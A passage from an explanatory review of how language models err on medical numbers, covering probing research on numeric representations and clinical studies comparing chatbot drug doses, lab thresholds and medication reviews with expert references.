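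In that 2025 evaluation, the system applied a threshold that contradicted UK guidelines for 11 patients. In each case a threshold did exist, but the system got its value wrong. It also misstated what a medicine contained five times. It variously described Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, as containing clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid. These errors concern names, but each time the system substituted a real drug or drug class rather than inventing one. Factual mistakes of every kind made up only 14% of its failures.

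Some medical numbers work as names. SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for health records, gives each clinical concept a code made of digits. A code that is not in the vocabulary refers to nothing, like the name of an invented drug. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and other recent models produce such codes. A few invented codes came up often, and many others appeared only a few times each. Software can catch all the invented codes by looking them up in the vocabulary.

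The standard account of hallucination predicts more errors on facts that are rare in the training text. In the same study, the researchers counted how often each concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and compared the counts with the models' error rates. Models invented more codes for rarer concepts, but the correlation was only −0.039, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because doctors often write "hypertension" but rarely write its code, so the code for a common concept can still be rare in the training text.

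### How far off the wrong numbers are

The argument for treating wrong numbers as a separate problem depends on their looking ordinary, and so on their size. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, offer the most direct comparison between the numerical mistakes of people and those of models. They classified the errors behind 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 79 involved numbers:

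| Error in the newspaper | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value, same number of digits | 29 | 30 million yen for 35 million |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 for June 2021 |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons for 20,000 tons |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel for per gallon |

About a third of the journalists' numerical errors were therefore mistakes of scale or unit. The researchers then applied the same categories to 375 wrong numerical answers from HaluEval, a 2023 collection of hallucinations, and 245 wrong answers from JTruthfulQA, a Japanese test of truthfulness. Only one of these 620 answers fell into the categories for digit errors, unit errors or miswritten Japanese characters. Most of the wrong numbers in HaluEval had the same number of digits as the correct one.

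However, the HaluEval errors were deliberate. Ren and colleagues explain that HaluEval's makers instructed ChatGPT to write an answer that sounded plausible but was incorrect. A model that follows this instruction will avoid absurd numbers. The result shows that ChatGPT could produce a believable wrong number on request in 2023, but not whether its accidental errors were equally believable.

Among the naturally occurring errors in JTruthfulQA, Iwamoto and colleagues found many names replaced by others of the same type, such as Shinzo Abe by another former prime minister of Japan. These errors are similar to wrong numbers that have the right number of digits. This suggests that plausible substitution happens with names as well as numbers, which weakens the case that the two kinds of error arise differently.

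Counting digits is also a crude way to measure error. Changing 100 mg to 900 mg multiplies the dose by nine without adding a digit, while changing 99 to 101 adds a digit but hardly matters. The newspaper is an imperfect comparison too, because its corrections include only the errors that got past editors. Editors presumably caught the most absurd numbers before printing, so journalists' first drafts may contain more errors of scale.

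Iwamoto's group also planted errors in newspaper articles and asked GPT-5.4 to find them. The model did relatively well on digit and unit errors, even when it needed outside knowledge to spot them. The researchers think this is because such errors usually produce values far from the true ones. For example, anyone can reject a record human body weight of 635 g without knowing that the record is 635 kg.

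Evidence from arithmetic gives less support to the idea that models' errors are small. *Benford's Curse* starts from the fact that numbers in ordinary text begin with small digits more often than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with the digit $d$ as

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. The researchers confirmed that a large body of training text follows this pattern. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote too many 1s and too few 8s and 9s. When it got an answer wrong, the first incorrect digit leaned even more strongly towards small values.

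Such a bias can cause large errors. If the 8 at the start of a number becomes a 1, the number is about eight times too small but has the same number of digits. The bias can also cause extraction errors. When asked to double the last number in a list ending with 1.81 and 8.26, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked 1.81. In general, the model identified the last number much more reliably when it began with 1 or 2 than when it began with 8 or 9. Switching off a small set of internal units that favoured particular digits corrected some of the errors, which suggests that the bias was one of their causes.

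### Reading a number from inside a model

Studies of models' internal workings could explain why some errors are near misses and others are not. Their main tool is the probe. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation (5,120 numbers in Llama 2 13B), which each layer of the network updates. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many prompts with known values, such as people's years of birth. They save the activation at one token and one layer and fit a simple formula that predicts the value from it. If the formula also predicts values well for examples left out of the fitting, the activation contains the value in a form that is easy to read.

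In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used a probe to look for the size of a number that appears in the prompt. The formula was

$$\log_2 \hat{v}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\hat{v}$ is the predicted value, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are what the researchers fit. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances correspond to equal ratios, so 5 is as far from 10 as 500 is from 1,000. In Mistral-7B, the typical prediction was off by 2.3% on simple artificial prompts and by 19% on text from scientific papers. The researchers call this encoding linear because a weighted sum of the activation is enough to recover the logarithm.

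This measure of size was too imprecise to separate close values. When the researchers used the predicted sizes to decide which of two numbers was larger, accuracy fell once the numbers were within a factor of two, and it was no better than chance when they were within about 15%. A model that relied only on this measure could easily confuse a dose with one 50% larger.

But models do have more information to use. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, examined models that have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999 and found that the representations of these tokens follow wave-like patterns. Waves can encode an exact value much as the hands of a clock do. The minute hand is in the same place at 2:10 and 3:10, but the hour hand has moved. Similarly, a wave that repeats every 10 can give the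 last digit of a number, and a slower wave can show roughly where the number lies between 0 and 999.

To read the exact value, a probe compares the activation with the wave pattern of each possible number and chooses the best match. In the version that Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) use in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, the score for the number $n$ is

$$\text{score}(n)=\sum_k a_k\,\sin(f_k n+\phi_k)\,z_k$$

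where $z_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th feature that the probe extracts from the activation, and $a_k$, $f_k$ and $\phi_k$ set the height, frequency and starting point of its wave. The probe has to recognise numbers that it never saw during fitting, so it can't simply memorise them.

Kadlčík and colleagues used a probe to read the numbers with nearly perfect accuracy in most of the models they tried. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe failed on only four tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those four to fit the wave pattern cut the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. OLMo 2 32B did not show the pattern clearly but still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can evidently add well without it.

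Most of this research uses bare sums, but Štefánik and colleagues also tested numbers in ordinary sentences, including medical ones. Their probes identified the exact number more than 90% of the time in most of the layers and models they examined. A small model that reads "potassium 4" in a note therefore probably has an exact internal record of the 4. When models misread short numbers, a vague internal representation is thus less likely to be the cause, although long numbers that span several tokens were harder to recover.

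In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines an approximate value with an exact digit. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum must end in 5. Together, the two results give 95. Tracing shows how one internal step affects the next, so it provides better evidence of how the model reaches its answer than a probe does.

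Either pathway could fail on its own. An error in the last digit alone would give a near miss, such as 94 instead of 95. An error in the size estimate alone might give 195, which is more than double the correct sum. The second kind of failure may be common, at least in small models. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, and most of its errors involved the first digit of the answer. Such errors are proportionally larger when the sum is small. Answering 898 instead of 798 is an error of 13%, but answering 298 instead of 198 is an error of 51%.

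Sun's group also found that the right answer was often present inside the model when it gave a wrong one. They placed probes at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the true sum. In the last few layers, both were right more than 90% of the time on a set of problems, half of which the model got wrong. To check whether the second probe had simply learned to add, the researchers showed that the two numbers in the question were already readable in an early layer, where the probe could not yet predict their sum. They conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the model sometimes fails to use.

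Yuchi and colleagues found an even wider gap between what a probe can read and what a model answers when they asked models which of two numbers is larger, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe on the activations of small open models picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, got 94% right. The small models made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation, so the errors came from mixing notations.

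### Confidence and refusal

In the *FactNet* test, GPT-4o declined to answer questions about numbers and names at nearly the same rate, so its refusals did not warn users which kind of answer was more likely to be wrong. It declined 2.4% of questions about dates, 2.5% about people and organisations, 2.6% about quantities and 2.4% about places, even though it got dates wrong almost three times as often as places. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' explanation that such errors arise because developers tune models for tests that reward guessing.

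Current models could refuse at quite different rates, because developers have since put much more effort into teaching models to express doubt. The cardiology study can't show whether they do, because its prompt told GPT-5.4 not to hedge.

A model's probabilities might show doubt that is missing from its wording. Yeh and colleagues tested five ways of turning such probabilities into a warning score for each phrase in the ChatGPT biographies. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen wrong phrase above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would get 50%. With probabilities from Llama 3 8B, the simplest method scored 57%. At its best setting, only 18% of the phrases it flagged were wrong, compared with 15% of all phrases. The best method, which also accounted for context and how common each word is, scored 78%.

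Names may cause particular trouble for these scores, because some of the scores often assign high uncertainty to informative words such as names. Many words could follow "He was born in", so the probability of a particular town can be low even when it is correct. The same should be true of a dose that could be 5, 10 or 20 mg. The test is also limited because ChatGPT wrote the biographies but other models supplied the probabilities. The scores therefore measure how unlikely the text was under those models rather than how confident ChatGPT was.

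For sums, the internal signals are much clearer. Kadlčík and colleagues found that two small models gave their wrong answers lower probabilities than their right ones. Sun and colleagues compared the digit Gemma was about to write with the digit their probe read as correct, and could tell right answers from wrong ones more than 90% of the time. In word problems that involved only addition, they used this signal to make the model redo the steps it flagged. This fixed up to 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the right ones wrong. But a model can work out a sum from the question, whereas if it never learned the dose of a drug, there may be no correct value inside it for a probe to find.

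### From sums to doses

Nearly all of this internal evidence concerns numbers that are in the prompt or can be calculated from it. It helps explain how a model might misread a creatinine result or miscalculate a weight-based dose, but not how a model recalls that the usual dose of a drug is 40 mg or why it would answer 80 mg instead.

The closest study of recalled numbers is Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They asked Llama 2 13B for facts such as birth years and town populations, and fitted probes to its activations while it processed each name. Probes using a handful of directions in the 5,120-dimensional activations accounted for 91% of the variation in the birth years the model gave, but only 43% of the variation in the elevations it gave for places.

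Heinzerling and Inui then altered the activations to see whether the answers would change. Llama 2 correctly gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. As the researchers pushed the activation further along one of the "birth year" directions, the answer moved to 1929, 1957 and 1968. So the model seems to store a recalled year as a position on a scale, and a small disturbance to that position could produce a slightly wrong year.

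The population answers changed less smoothly. For the German town of Zittau, the model's answer was 40,000. Pushing the activation down gave 25,000 and eventually 12,000. Pushing it up made the answer jump to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which look like the populations of China and the world. A shift along an internal scale can therefore produce a familiar number that is far from the truth. The same might happen with doses, since 5, 10, 20 and 40 mg appear far more often in the model's training data than the values between them.

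Wrong doses may look reasonable because a model stores the approximate size of a dose but loses the exact value, then outputs a common dose nearby. This is still a guess. Heinzerling and Inui tested a model that is now old, using well-known people and places. They measured the model's answers, right or wrong, but did not study how its mistakes arose. A wrong dose could also come from a different entry on the drug's label, just as GPT-4o gave death dates as birth dates.

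An experiment on doses could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need several hundred drugs that each have one accepted starting dose for adults, and a recent model with open weights, because they can't inspect the activations of most commercial models. The model would answer several times for each drug without consulting any sources, and the researchers would save its activations just before it wrote the dose. They would then train a probe to predict the logarithm of the correct dose from those activations, using some classes of drug, and test it on others.

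If the model wrote a wrong dose while the probe read a value close to the correct one, the model had the information and failed to use it, as Gemma often did with sums. If the probe instead found only a dose typical of similar drugs, the model was probably guessing from the drug's class. Doses are so regular that always predicting the typical dose for a drug's class would often come close, so the researchers would have to compare the probe with that simple rule. They could also push the activations up and down, as Heinzerling and Inui did, and see whether the answer moved to the next tablet strength or jumped to a distant one.

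A second test, which also works on commercial models, would be to divide each wrong dose by the correct one. A model that has learned only the approximate size of the dose should produce ratios spread around 1, mostly between 0.5 and 2. Misplaced decimal points would produce clusters at 10 and 0.1, and confusion between milligrams and micrograms would produce them at 1,000 and 0.001. If the model was using real values from the wrong place, many of its wrong doses would exactly match another entry for the same drug, such as the maximum dose or the dose for a different disease.

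## Doses: what clinical evaluations found

A model that has learned all the doses of the antibiotic vancomycin can still pick the wrong one, because the right dose depends on the disease, the route, the patient's weight and how well the kidneys clear the drug. An adult with a *C. difficile* infection of the gut swallows 125 mg four times a day, whatever their weight. For a bloodstream infection, a 70 kg adult gets vancomycin into a vein, usually more than 1,000 mg at a time, with longer gaps between doses if their kidneys are weak.

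Clinical researchers usually report what share of a model's doses matched a reference. Fewer report how far off the wrong doses were, or whether they were too high or too low, although size and direction affect the harm to the patient and the chance that someone notices the error. The best-documented studies tested models from August 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what current models can do.

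### Patients with failing kidneys

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) described three hypothetical patients to six freely available chatbots between July and September 2025. They asked for doses of the antibiotic cefepime for a 25-year-old woman whose kidneys had suddenly stopped producing urine and an 11-year-old boy on continuous dialysis. They asked for a dose of another antibiotic, meropenem, for a 10 kg toddler whose dialysis machine was running at an unusually high flow to clear ammonia from her blood. Each dose had to keep the drug's blood concentration constantly above the level that stops the bacteria.

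Before the test, the researchers, who included kidney specialists, intensive-care doctors and pharmacists, agreed on their own answers based on the published literature. Six of them put each case to every chatbot, producing 18 first answers per tool. They counted a dose as a full match only if the amount, interval and infusion time were all the same, and counted a refusal as a mismatch. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

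| Tool | Match with specialists' answer | Match with Lexicomp | Average spread when one user repeated the question | Answers whose cited sources were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% | 18 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% | 14 of 14 |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% | 15 of 15 |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% | 5 of 6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 50% | 42% | 469% | 14 of 14 |
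| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 28% | 6% | 248% | 2 of 3 |

The last column matters most for comparing wrong numbers with invented facts. ChatGPT cited sources in 14 of its 18 answers. All the sources were real, although it attached one of them to the wrong claim. Only half of its doses matched, so some answers must have combined real sources with a dose that the specialists would not have given.

ChatGPT used equations for how the body distributes and clears a drug in 15 of 18 answers, more than any other tool, and the researchers judged them appropriate every time. But OpenEvidence and Perplexity, which used no equations, matched the specialists more often than ChatGPT did. Finding a published regimen seems to have worked better than deriving one, although the evaluation covered only three patients, too few to be sure.

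In one of its answers for the toddler, Claude got the dose wrong after doing earlier steps correctly. It correctly scaled the dialysis flow to the child's size, at about 1,390 mL an hour, and applied basic equations to a published model of how patients clear meropenem. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without showing how it got there. For a 10 kg child that is 32 to 40 mg per kilogram a day, while the specialists' range was 80 to 120. Claude also restated its dose as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram an hour, ten times the correct 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who set the pump by the daily total would give at most half the dose the specialists recommended, while one who used the hourly rate would give at least two and a half times their dose.

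Admitting doubt did not make an answer more reliable. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers, Copilot in one and ChatGPT in none, but Claude did no better than Copilot.

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), from Thilo Bertsche's group at Leipzig University, covered many more patients but tested older models. The group gave four chatbots the discharge drug list and kidney filtration rate of each of 100 patients from a geriatric rehabilitation ward, and asked whether any dose should change. The patients were on about 11 drugs each. The chatbots were ChatGPT running GPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite, a tool for searching research papers. The group asked in English and German and repeated the questions eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers. All of them date from October 2024, so the scores are out of date.

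A pharmacist compared the answers with a German dosing database and the manufacturers' product information, and scored each out of 21 points. Correct and accurate doses earned up to 8 points, and the rest were for criteria such as completeness and references. ChatGPT's median score of 76% in English is therefore not the percentage of its doses that were right.

For ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite, quality fell as kidney function fell, with weak correlations of −0.22 to −0.36. The pharmacist's rating of possible harm rose somewhat more clearly, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48, though the average harm stayed mild even in the worst group. Bertsche's group suggest that patients with reduced kidney function may be under-represented in the training data. A simpler possibility is that "no change needed" is usually the right answer when the kidneys work well, and a chatbot can give it without using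 any thresholds. Only 8 of the 100 patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, so the study can't show how the chatbots would have handled patients as ill as those in *User Beware*.

The Leipzig prompt also left out much of what a dose depends on, including body weight, the reason for each drug and how long the patient would take it. The researchers did this to imitate a doctor's quick query. For some drugs, the best answer to such a query would be to ask for the missing facts.

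### The same question, a different dose

Unlike a reference book, the chatbots in Hambrick and colleagues' test often gave a different dose when asked the same question again. For each tool, one researcher asked every question three times, each time in a new browser session. The spread in the table is the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose, as a percentage of the lowest. ChatGPT's average spread was 469%, so its highest dose was typically almost six times its lowest. The largest spread for any tool was 1,000%, which means the highest dose was 11 times the lowest. At least one of those two doses must have been off by more than a factor of three.

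Experts also accept a range of doses in such cases, but a narrower one. For the toddler's meropenem, the specialists' range is 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day. The highest dose is 1.5 times the lowest, which is about the same as OpenEvidence's average spread.

The Leipzig study is compatible with this, although it describes the chatbots' answers as highly reproducible. Bertsche's group compared average quality scores on two dates, not the doses themselves. If a chatbot doubled one patient's dose on the first date and another patient's on the second, its average would stay the same while both patients' advice changed. Even on this measure, Gemini's scores for correct doses differed significantly between the two dates for patients on 10 to 14 drugs.

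*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, by having it review the same real patients' medicines ten times. A second model graded each review from 0 to 1 against a clinician's findings. The best and worst reviews of the same patient differed by 0.55 on average, and only 14% of patients got reviews of consistent quality. The grading model's scores for the same review barely changed, so it caused little of this variation.

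Asking a model the same question several times can expose an unreliable dose that looks reasonable on its own. A doctor who asks once sees only one figure and can't tell that the answers vary. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence that a dose is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

### How large the errors are, and in which direction

Intravenous feeding is a good test of dose size because one plan contains many doses. *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots' performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition*, published in October 2026, compared a pharmacist's plans for simulated intensive-care patients with 30 plans produced by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

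| Component | ChatGPT, median difference | Gemini, median difference | Perplexity, median difference | Plans within 20% of the pharmacist's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | +50% | +49% | +30% | 20% |
| Fat | +200% | +100% | +120% | 12% |
| Potassium | +180% | +50% | +88% | 5% |
| Magnesium | +71% | 0% | +17% | 24% |
| Calcium | +25% | −90% | −13% | 43% |

The potassium figures are the most worrying because potassium leaves little room for error. Of the 30 plans, 20 gave a potassium dose, and only one of those was within 20% of the pharmacist's. On average, the chatbots' doses were 40 mEq a day too high. A reviewer could still find such a dose plausible, since some patients need 80 mEq a day.

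Gemini's median calcium dose was a tenth of the pharmacist's, as a slipped decimal point or a confusion of units would produce. But only seven plans from the three chatbots gave calcium, so the low median may come from one or two answers.

Errors can run in a consistent direction without being obvious from a model's overall score. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from August 2026, tested how long ChatGPT and Gemini would have patients stop blood thinners before regional anaesthesia, which includes injections near the spine. If the gap is too short, the needle can cause bleeding that presses on the spinal cord. The reference was the 2025 guideline of the American Society of Regional Anesthesia. ChatGPT agreed with it 64% of the time and Gemini 62%, but their errors differed:

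| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the guideline | 64% | 62% |
| Gap too short (dangerous) | 20% | 12% |
| Gap too long (cautious) | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time | 16% | 4% |

All of ChatGPT's wrong times were on the dangerous side. Most of Gemini's were on the cautious side, but these are also risky because a patient who stops a blood thinner for too long may develop a clot.

*Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Suppan, Fubini and colleagues, 2025) is an older study but still valuable because it lists every chatbot dose next to the correct one. In June 2024, the team asked three chatbots for the maximum safe dose of a local anaesthetic in ten simulated cases. Too much of these drugs in the blood can cause seizures and stop the heart. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, exceeded the safe maximum in nine of the ten cases. Copilot exceeded it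 in six of the nine cases it answered. Gemini 1.0 gave only three doses and otherwise advised consulting a specialist.

ChatGPT's nine unsafe doses were 1.2 to 6.8 times the correct ones, with a median of 2.2. The four largest ratios came from the four cases that mixed two anaesthetics. Each drug in a mixture uses up part of the safe total, so a model that gives the limit for one drug alone will exceed the safe dose. In one of these cases, the remaining safe amount of lidocaine was 40 mg, but ChatGPT and Copilot both answered 270 mg.

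None of the nine errors reached a factor of ten, which gives some support to the premise that models' wrong numbers stay near the right size, but only if "near" is defined loosely. Only three were within a factor of two, the test suggested earlier. In the feeding plans, the median potassium dose was exactly double the pharmacist's, so about half were further off. Errors of this size can harm a patient, and most are too small to look like typing mistakes.

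The direction of the error varies with the task. The chatbots' doses of anaesthetics, fat and potassium were mostly too high, Claude's meropenem total was too low, and ChatGPT's gaps for blood thinners were too short. Several of these errors could arise when a model starts from the standard figure and leaves out an adjustment, which puts the error in the opposite direction to the adjustment. Adjustments for frail patients and those with weak kidneys usually lower the dose, so leaving them out produces an overdose.

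The blood thinner study is the recent study most similar to the anaesthetic test, and its chatbots still gave the wrong time, or no time, in more than a third of answers. But it didn't test anaesthetic doses, so it can't show whether a current model would repeat the 2024 errors.

### When the references disagree

Whether a dose counts as wrong can depend on which source the grader uses, as with blood-pressure targets. For lidocaine with adrenaline, a common dental anaesthetic, the manufacturer's official product information allows 4.4 mg per kilogram, up to 300 mg. The *British National Formulary*, Britain's standard drug reference, allows 7 mg per kilogram, up to 500 mg. Both limits appear in a 2026 review, *Local Anaesthetic Systemic Toxicity in Dental and Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery*. For a 60 kg adult, the limits are 264 mg and 420 mg, so an answer of 400 mg is about 50% too high by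 the first and acceptable by the second.

Suppan and colleagues judged ChatGPT's doses by a strict standard, the rules they had built into their own dose calculator. These rules cap the weight used in the calculation at 70 kg and often replace the patient's actual weight with an ideal one. They then cut the dose by 20% for any one of several conditions, such as age over 70, pregnancy or a failing liver, and by 30% for two or more. By these rules, 90% of ChatGPT's doses were unsafe. When the researchers judged the same answers using only the patient's ideal weight, 70% were unsafe, and with actual weight, 40% were.

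The simpler weight-based method is more common in practice, as the researchers acknowledge, and human anaesthetists do not all follow the strict rules either. A later study, *Potentially unsafe doses of local anesthetics in axillary brachial plexus block* (Suppan, Samer and Savoldelli, 2026), applied four increasingly strict sets of rules to the doses that 2,395 real patients had received. According to *Evaluation of the Impact of a Mobile App (LoAD Calc)* (2026), a trial of the same calculator, doctors often work out dose limits in their heads, which is error-prone when they must allow for age, illness, the injection site and other drugs.

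In *User Beware*, the ranking also depends on the reference standard. Claude matched the specialists' answers 69% of the time, which put it joint second, but matched Lexicomp only 28% of the time, which put it second from last. OpenEvidence came first and Gemini last by both standards, so those two placings are more reliable than the order of the tools in between.

Experts applying the same standard may still disagree about how serious an error is. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) reports a test from autumn 2023, when the best model available to the researchers was GPT-4. Four models wrote full drug lists for seven simulated intensive-care patients, and seven specialist pharmacists reviewed every list without knowing which model wrote it. The pharmacists identified at least one life-threatening recommendation in 16% of their reviews of GPT-4's lists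 and 57% of their reviews of Claude 2's.

All eight of the GPT-4 objections that pharmacists rated life-threatening concerned the drug lists for three patients. Seven pharmacists reviewed each of those lists, and in 13 of the 21 reviews they saw nothing life-threatening. Most objections were milder. Across all seven cases, a typical reviewer found only one overt error in GPT-4's lists, 19 drugs for which there may have been a better choice, and 7 drugs that the patient had no reason to take.

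These models are long out of date. The closest newer evidence on intensive care comes from the kidney and feeding studies, in which chatbots of 2025 and 2026 still gave many doses that specialists would not. Neither study had the chatbots write a complete drug list, so the results do not measure progress since 2023.

### Where the models do well

The strongest evidence for the models comes from arithmetic. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and three models on nine dose calculations between June and August 2024. The nurses averaged 93%. ChatGPT-4o and a version of Claude 3 got all nine right. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got three wrong, and each wrong dose was too low.

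One question concerned a 10 kg child who needed the painkiller dipyrone at 10 mg per kilogram from a bottle containing 1.25 g per 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL. On the hardest question, 17% of the nurses were wrong, although they had 11 years' experience on average and do such calculations at work. Expecting a chatbot to make no errors would therefore hold it to a standard that experienced nurses do not meet.

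But the questions supplied the dose the doctor had ordered, so they did not test whether a model could work out how much dipyrone a child should get, check whether the child's kidneys could clear it, or judge whether the drug was suitable. Levin and colleagues tested the last step of dosing and the kidney studies tested the earlier ones, so their results are compatible. By 2024 the better models could reliably turn an order into a volume, but in 2025 several popular chatbots still often failed to choose the right order.

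Nine questions are also too few to show that a model is safe. A model that gets one calculation in five wrong has a 13% chance of answering all nine correctly. The result is still believable for current models because they are far better at mathematics than those of 2024.

Tests of OpenEvidence provide the best evidence that a chatbot can also choose the right dose. It matched the specialists 94% of the time on the kidney patients. In a 2026 study summarised in Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026), Surbaugh and Moeller asked four tools how to start long-acting antipsychotic injections and what to do when a patient misses one. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate, with one wrong answer, while ChatGPT was 40% accurate. Most of the errors concerned missed doses, where the answer depends most on the individual because the right step usually changes with the drug and the time since the last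 injection.

A tool that is right 95% of the time will still make mistakes, so these results are consistent with the dangerously high dose of a heart drug that the UW School of Pharmacy reported. If only one in a hundred of OpenEvidence's 30 million monthly questions asked for a dose, an error rate of 5% would mean 15,000 wrong doses a month. The error rate for everyday questions is probably lower, since researchers pick difficult ones. Bergsbaken, who led the Wisconsin study, advises using such tools "in tandem with other resources".

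In the one direct comparison on general drug questions, pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher than those of any chatbot. Ipema and colleagues (also summarised by Pharmacy Times) gave five chatbots 30 questions that drug-information pharmacists had already answered. OpenEvidence scored highest among the chatbots, with 17.8 points out of 25, compared with 15.7 for ChatGPT. The score covered completeness, evidence and relevance as well as accuracy, so the pharmacists' lead may not come from more accurate doses.

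Older results were already fairly good on simple questions. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a scoping review from March 2026, includes a study in which GPT-4 gave the correct dosage 84% of the time, more often than GPT-3.5 or Google's Bard. The rate varied with the disease and the part of the body affected.

### A correct dose for a different patient

Some wrong doses are correct for a different patient, such as an adult's paracetamol dose given to a child. In Hambrick and colleagues' test, Microsoft's Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient producing no urine. In someone whose kidneys have stopped working, the drug can build up and damage the nervous system. But 6,000 mg is the highest daily dose under US labelling for an adult with healthy kidneys, so checking whether it is a real dose of cefepime would not reveal the error.

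The anaesthetic study allows a rough count of the two kinds of error. Of ChatGPT's nine unsafe doses, four exceeded the limit based on actual weight alone, and therefore also the strict limit, which is never higher. The other five were within the usual limit for a healthy person of the same weight, and many anaesthetists would accept them for such a patient. They were unsafe only because ChatGPT failed to adjust for the patient's build, age, illnesses or other drugs. This is a count of nine answers from one old model, and no larger study has yet sorted wrong doses in this way.

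The NHS study sorted failures by cause, in 277 real patients. Its researchers gave gpt-oss-120b each patient's coded medical record, without access to a drug reference, and asked it to find medication problems and propose what to do. A clinician then judged the results. The model flagged every one of the 206 patients who had a problem, but its review was entirely correct for only 47% of all 277. The researchers identified 178 separate failures:

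| Cause of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Acting with too little information, or missing a risk | 51 |
| Applying standard guidance without adjusting it to the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | 30 |
| Getting the facts wrong | 25 |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 |

The wrong thresholds described earlier are among the 25 factual errors. The other 153 failures, 86% of the total, were mistakes of context, and several involved correct numbers. One woman was taking ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg dose together because her doctor intended a total of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model mistook the 1.25 mg prescription for a duplicate and recommended stopping it, which would have cut her dose by a third. The model also recommended that an 80-year-old woman with heart failure and advanced frailty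 restart all four heart drugs she had come off nine months before. That advice might have suited a younger patient.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* is the best evidence against treating wrong numbers as the main danger in medication advice. If its results hold elsewhere, a model that remembered every dose perfectly would still make 86% of the mistakes, because those come from ignoring context. But the task was to review existing prescriptions, where the doses are already in the record and the main decision is whether to change something. When a doctor asks a chatbot how much cefepime to give, the number is the whole answer. The 86% is a share of all failures in the review, so it doesn't show how many wrong doses come from ignoring context.

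The researchers also gave the model less context than a doctor would have. It received only coded data, without the free-text notes where a doctor might record a patient's wishes or the reason for an unusual dose, and it had no way to request further details. Missing information may therefore explain some of its failures of judgement. The clinician saw the model's conclusions before forming a view, which probably increased agreement between the two.

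A clinician also rated the harm that would have resulted if someone had followed each piece of faulty advice without checking it. The rating was no harm in 48% of cases, mild harm in 44% and moderate harm in 7.5%. In the one failure rated as potentially severe, which did not involve a wrong number, the model advised stopping verapamil immediately without recognising that the patient was taking it to control their heart rate.

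## Laboratory values, reference ranges and thresholds

Many dose adjustments depend on a measurement, such as the level of potassium in the blood. A model has three tasks in using a measurement and can fail at any of them. Suppose a patient with kidney disease takes ramipril, which can raise potassium, and asks a chatbot about a result of 5.3 mmol/L. The model has to read the 5.3 correctly from the record. It needs the normal range, about 3.5 to 5.0, to tell the patient that the result is high. It also needs the threshold for stopping the drug, and Britain's NICE advises stopping ramipril only at 6.0 or above. A model that mistook the top of the normal range for this threshold would tell the patient to stop a drug they need.

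### Reading and comparing vital signs

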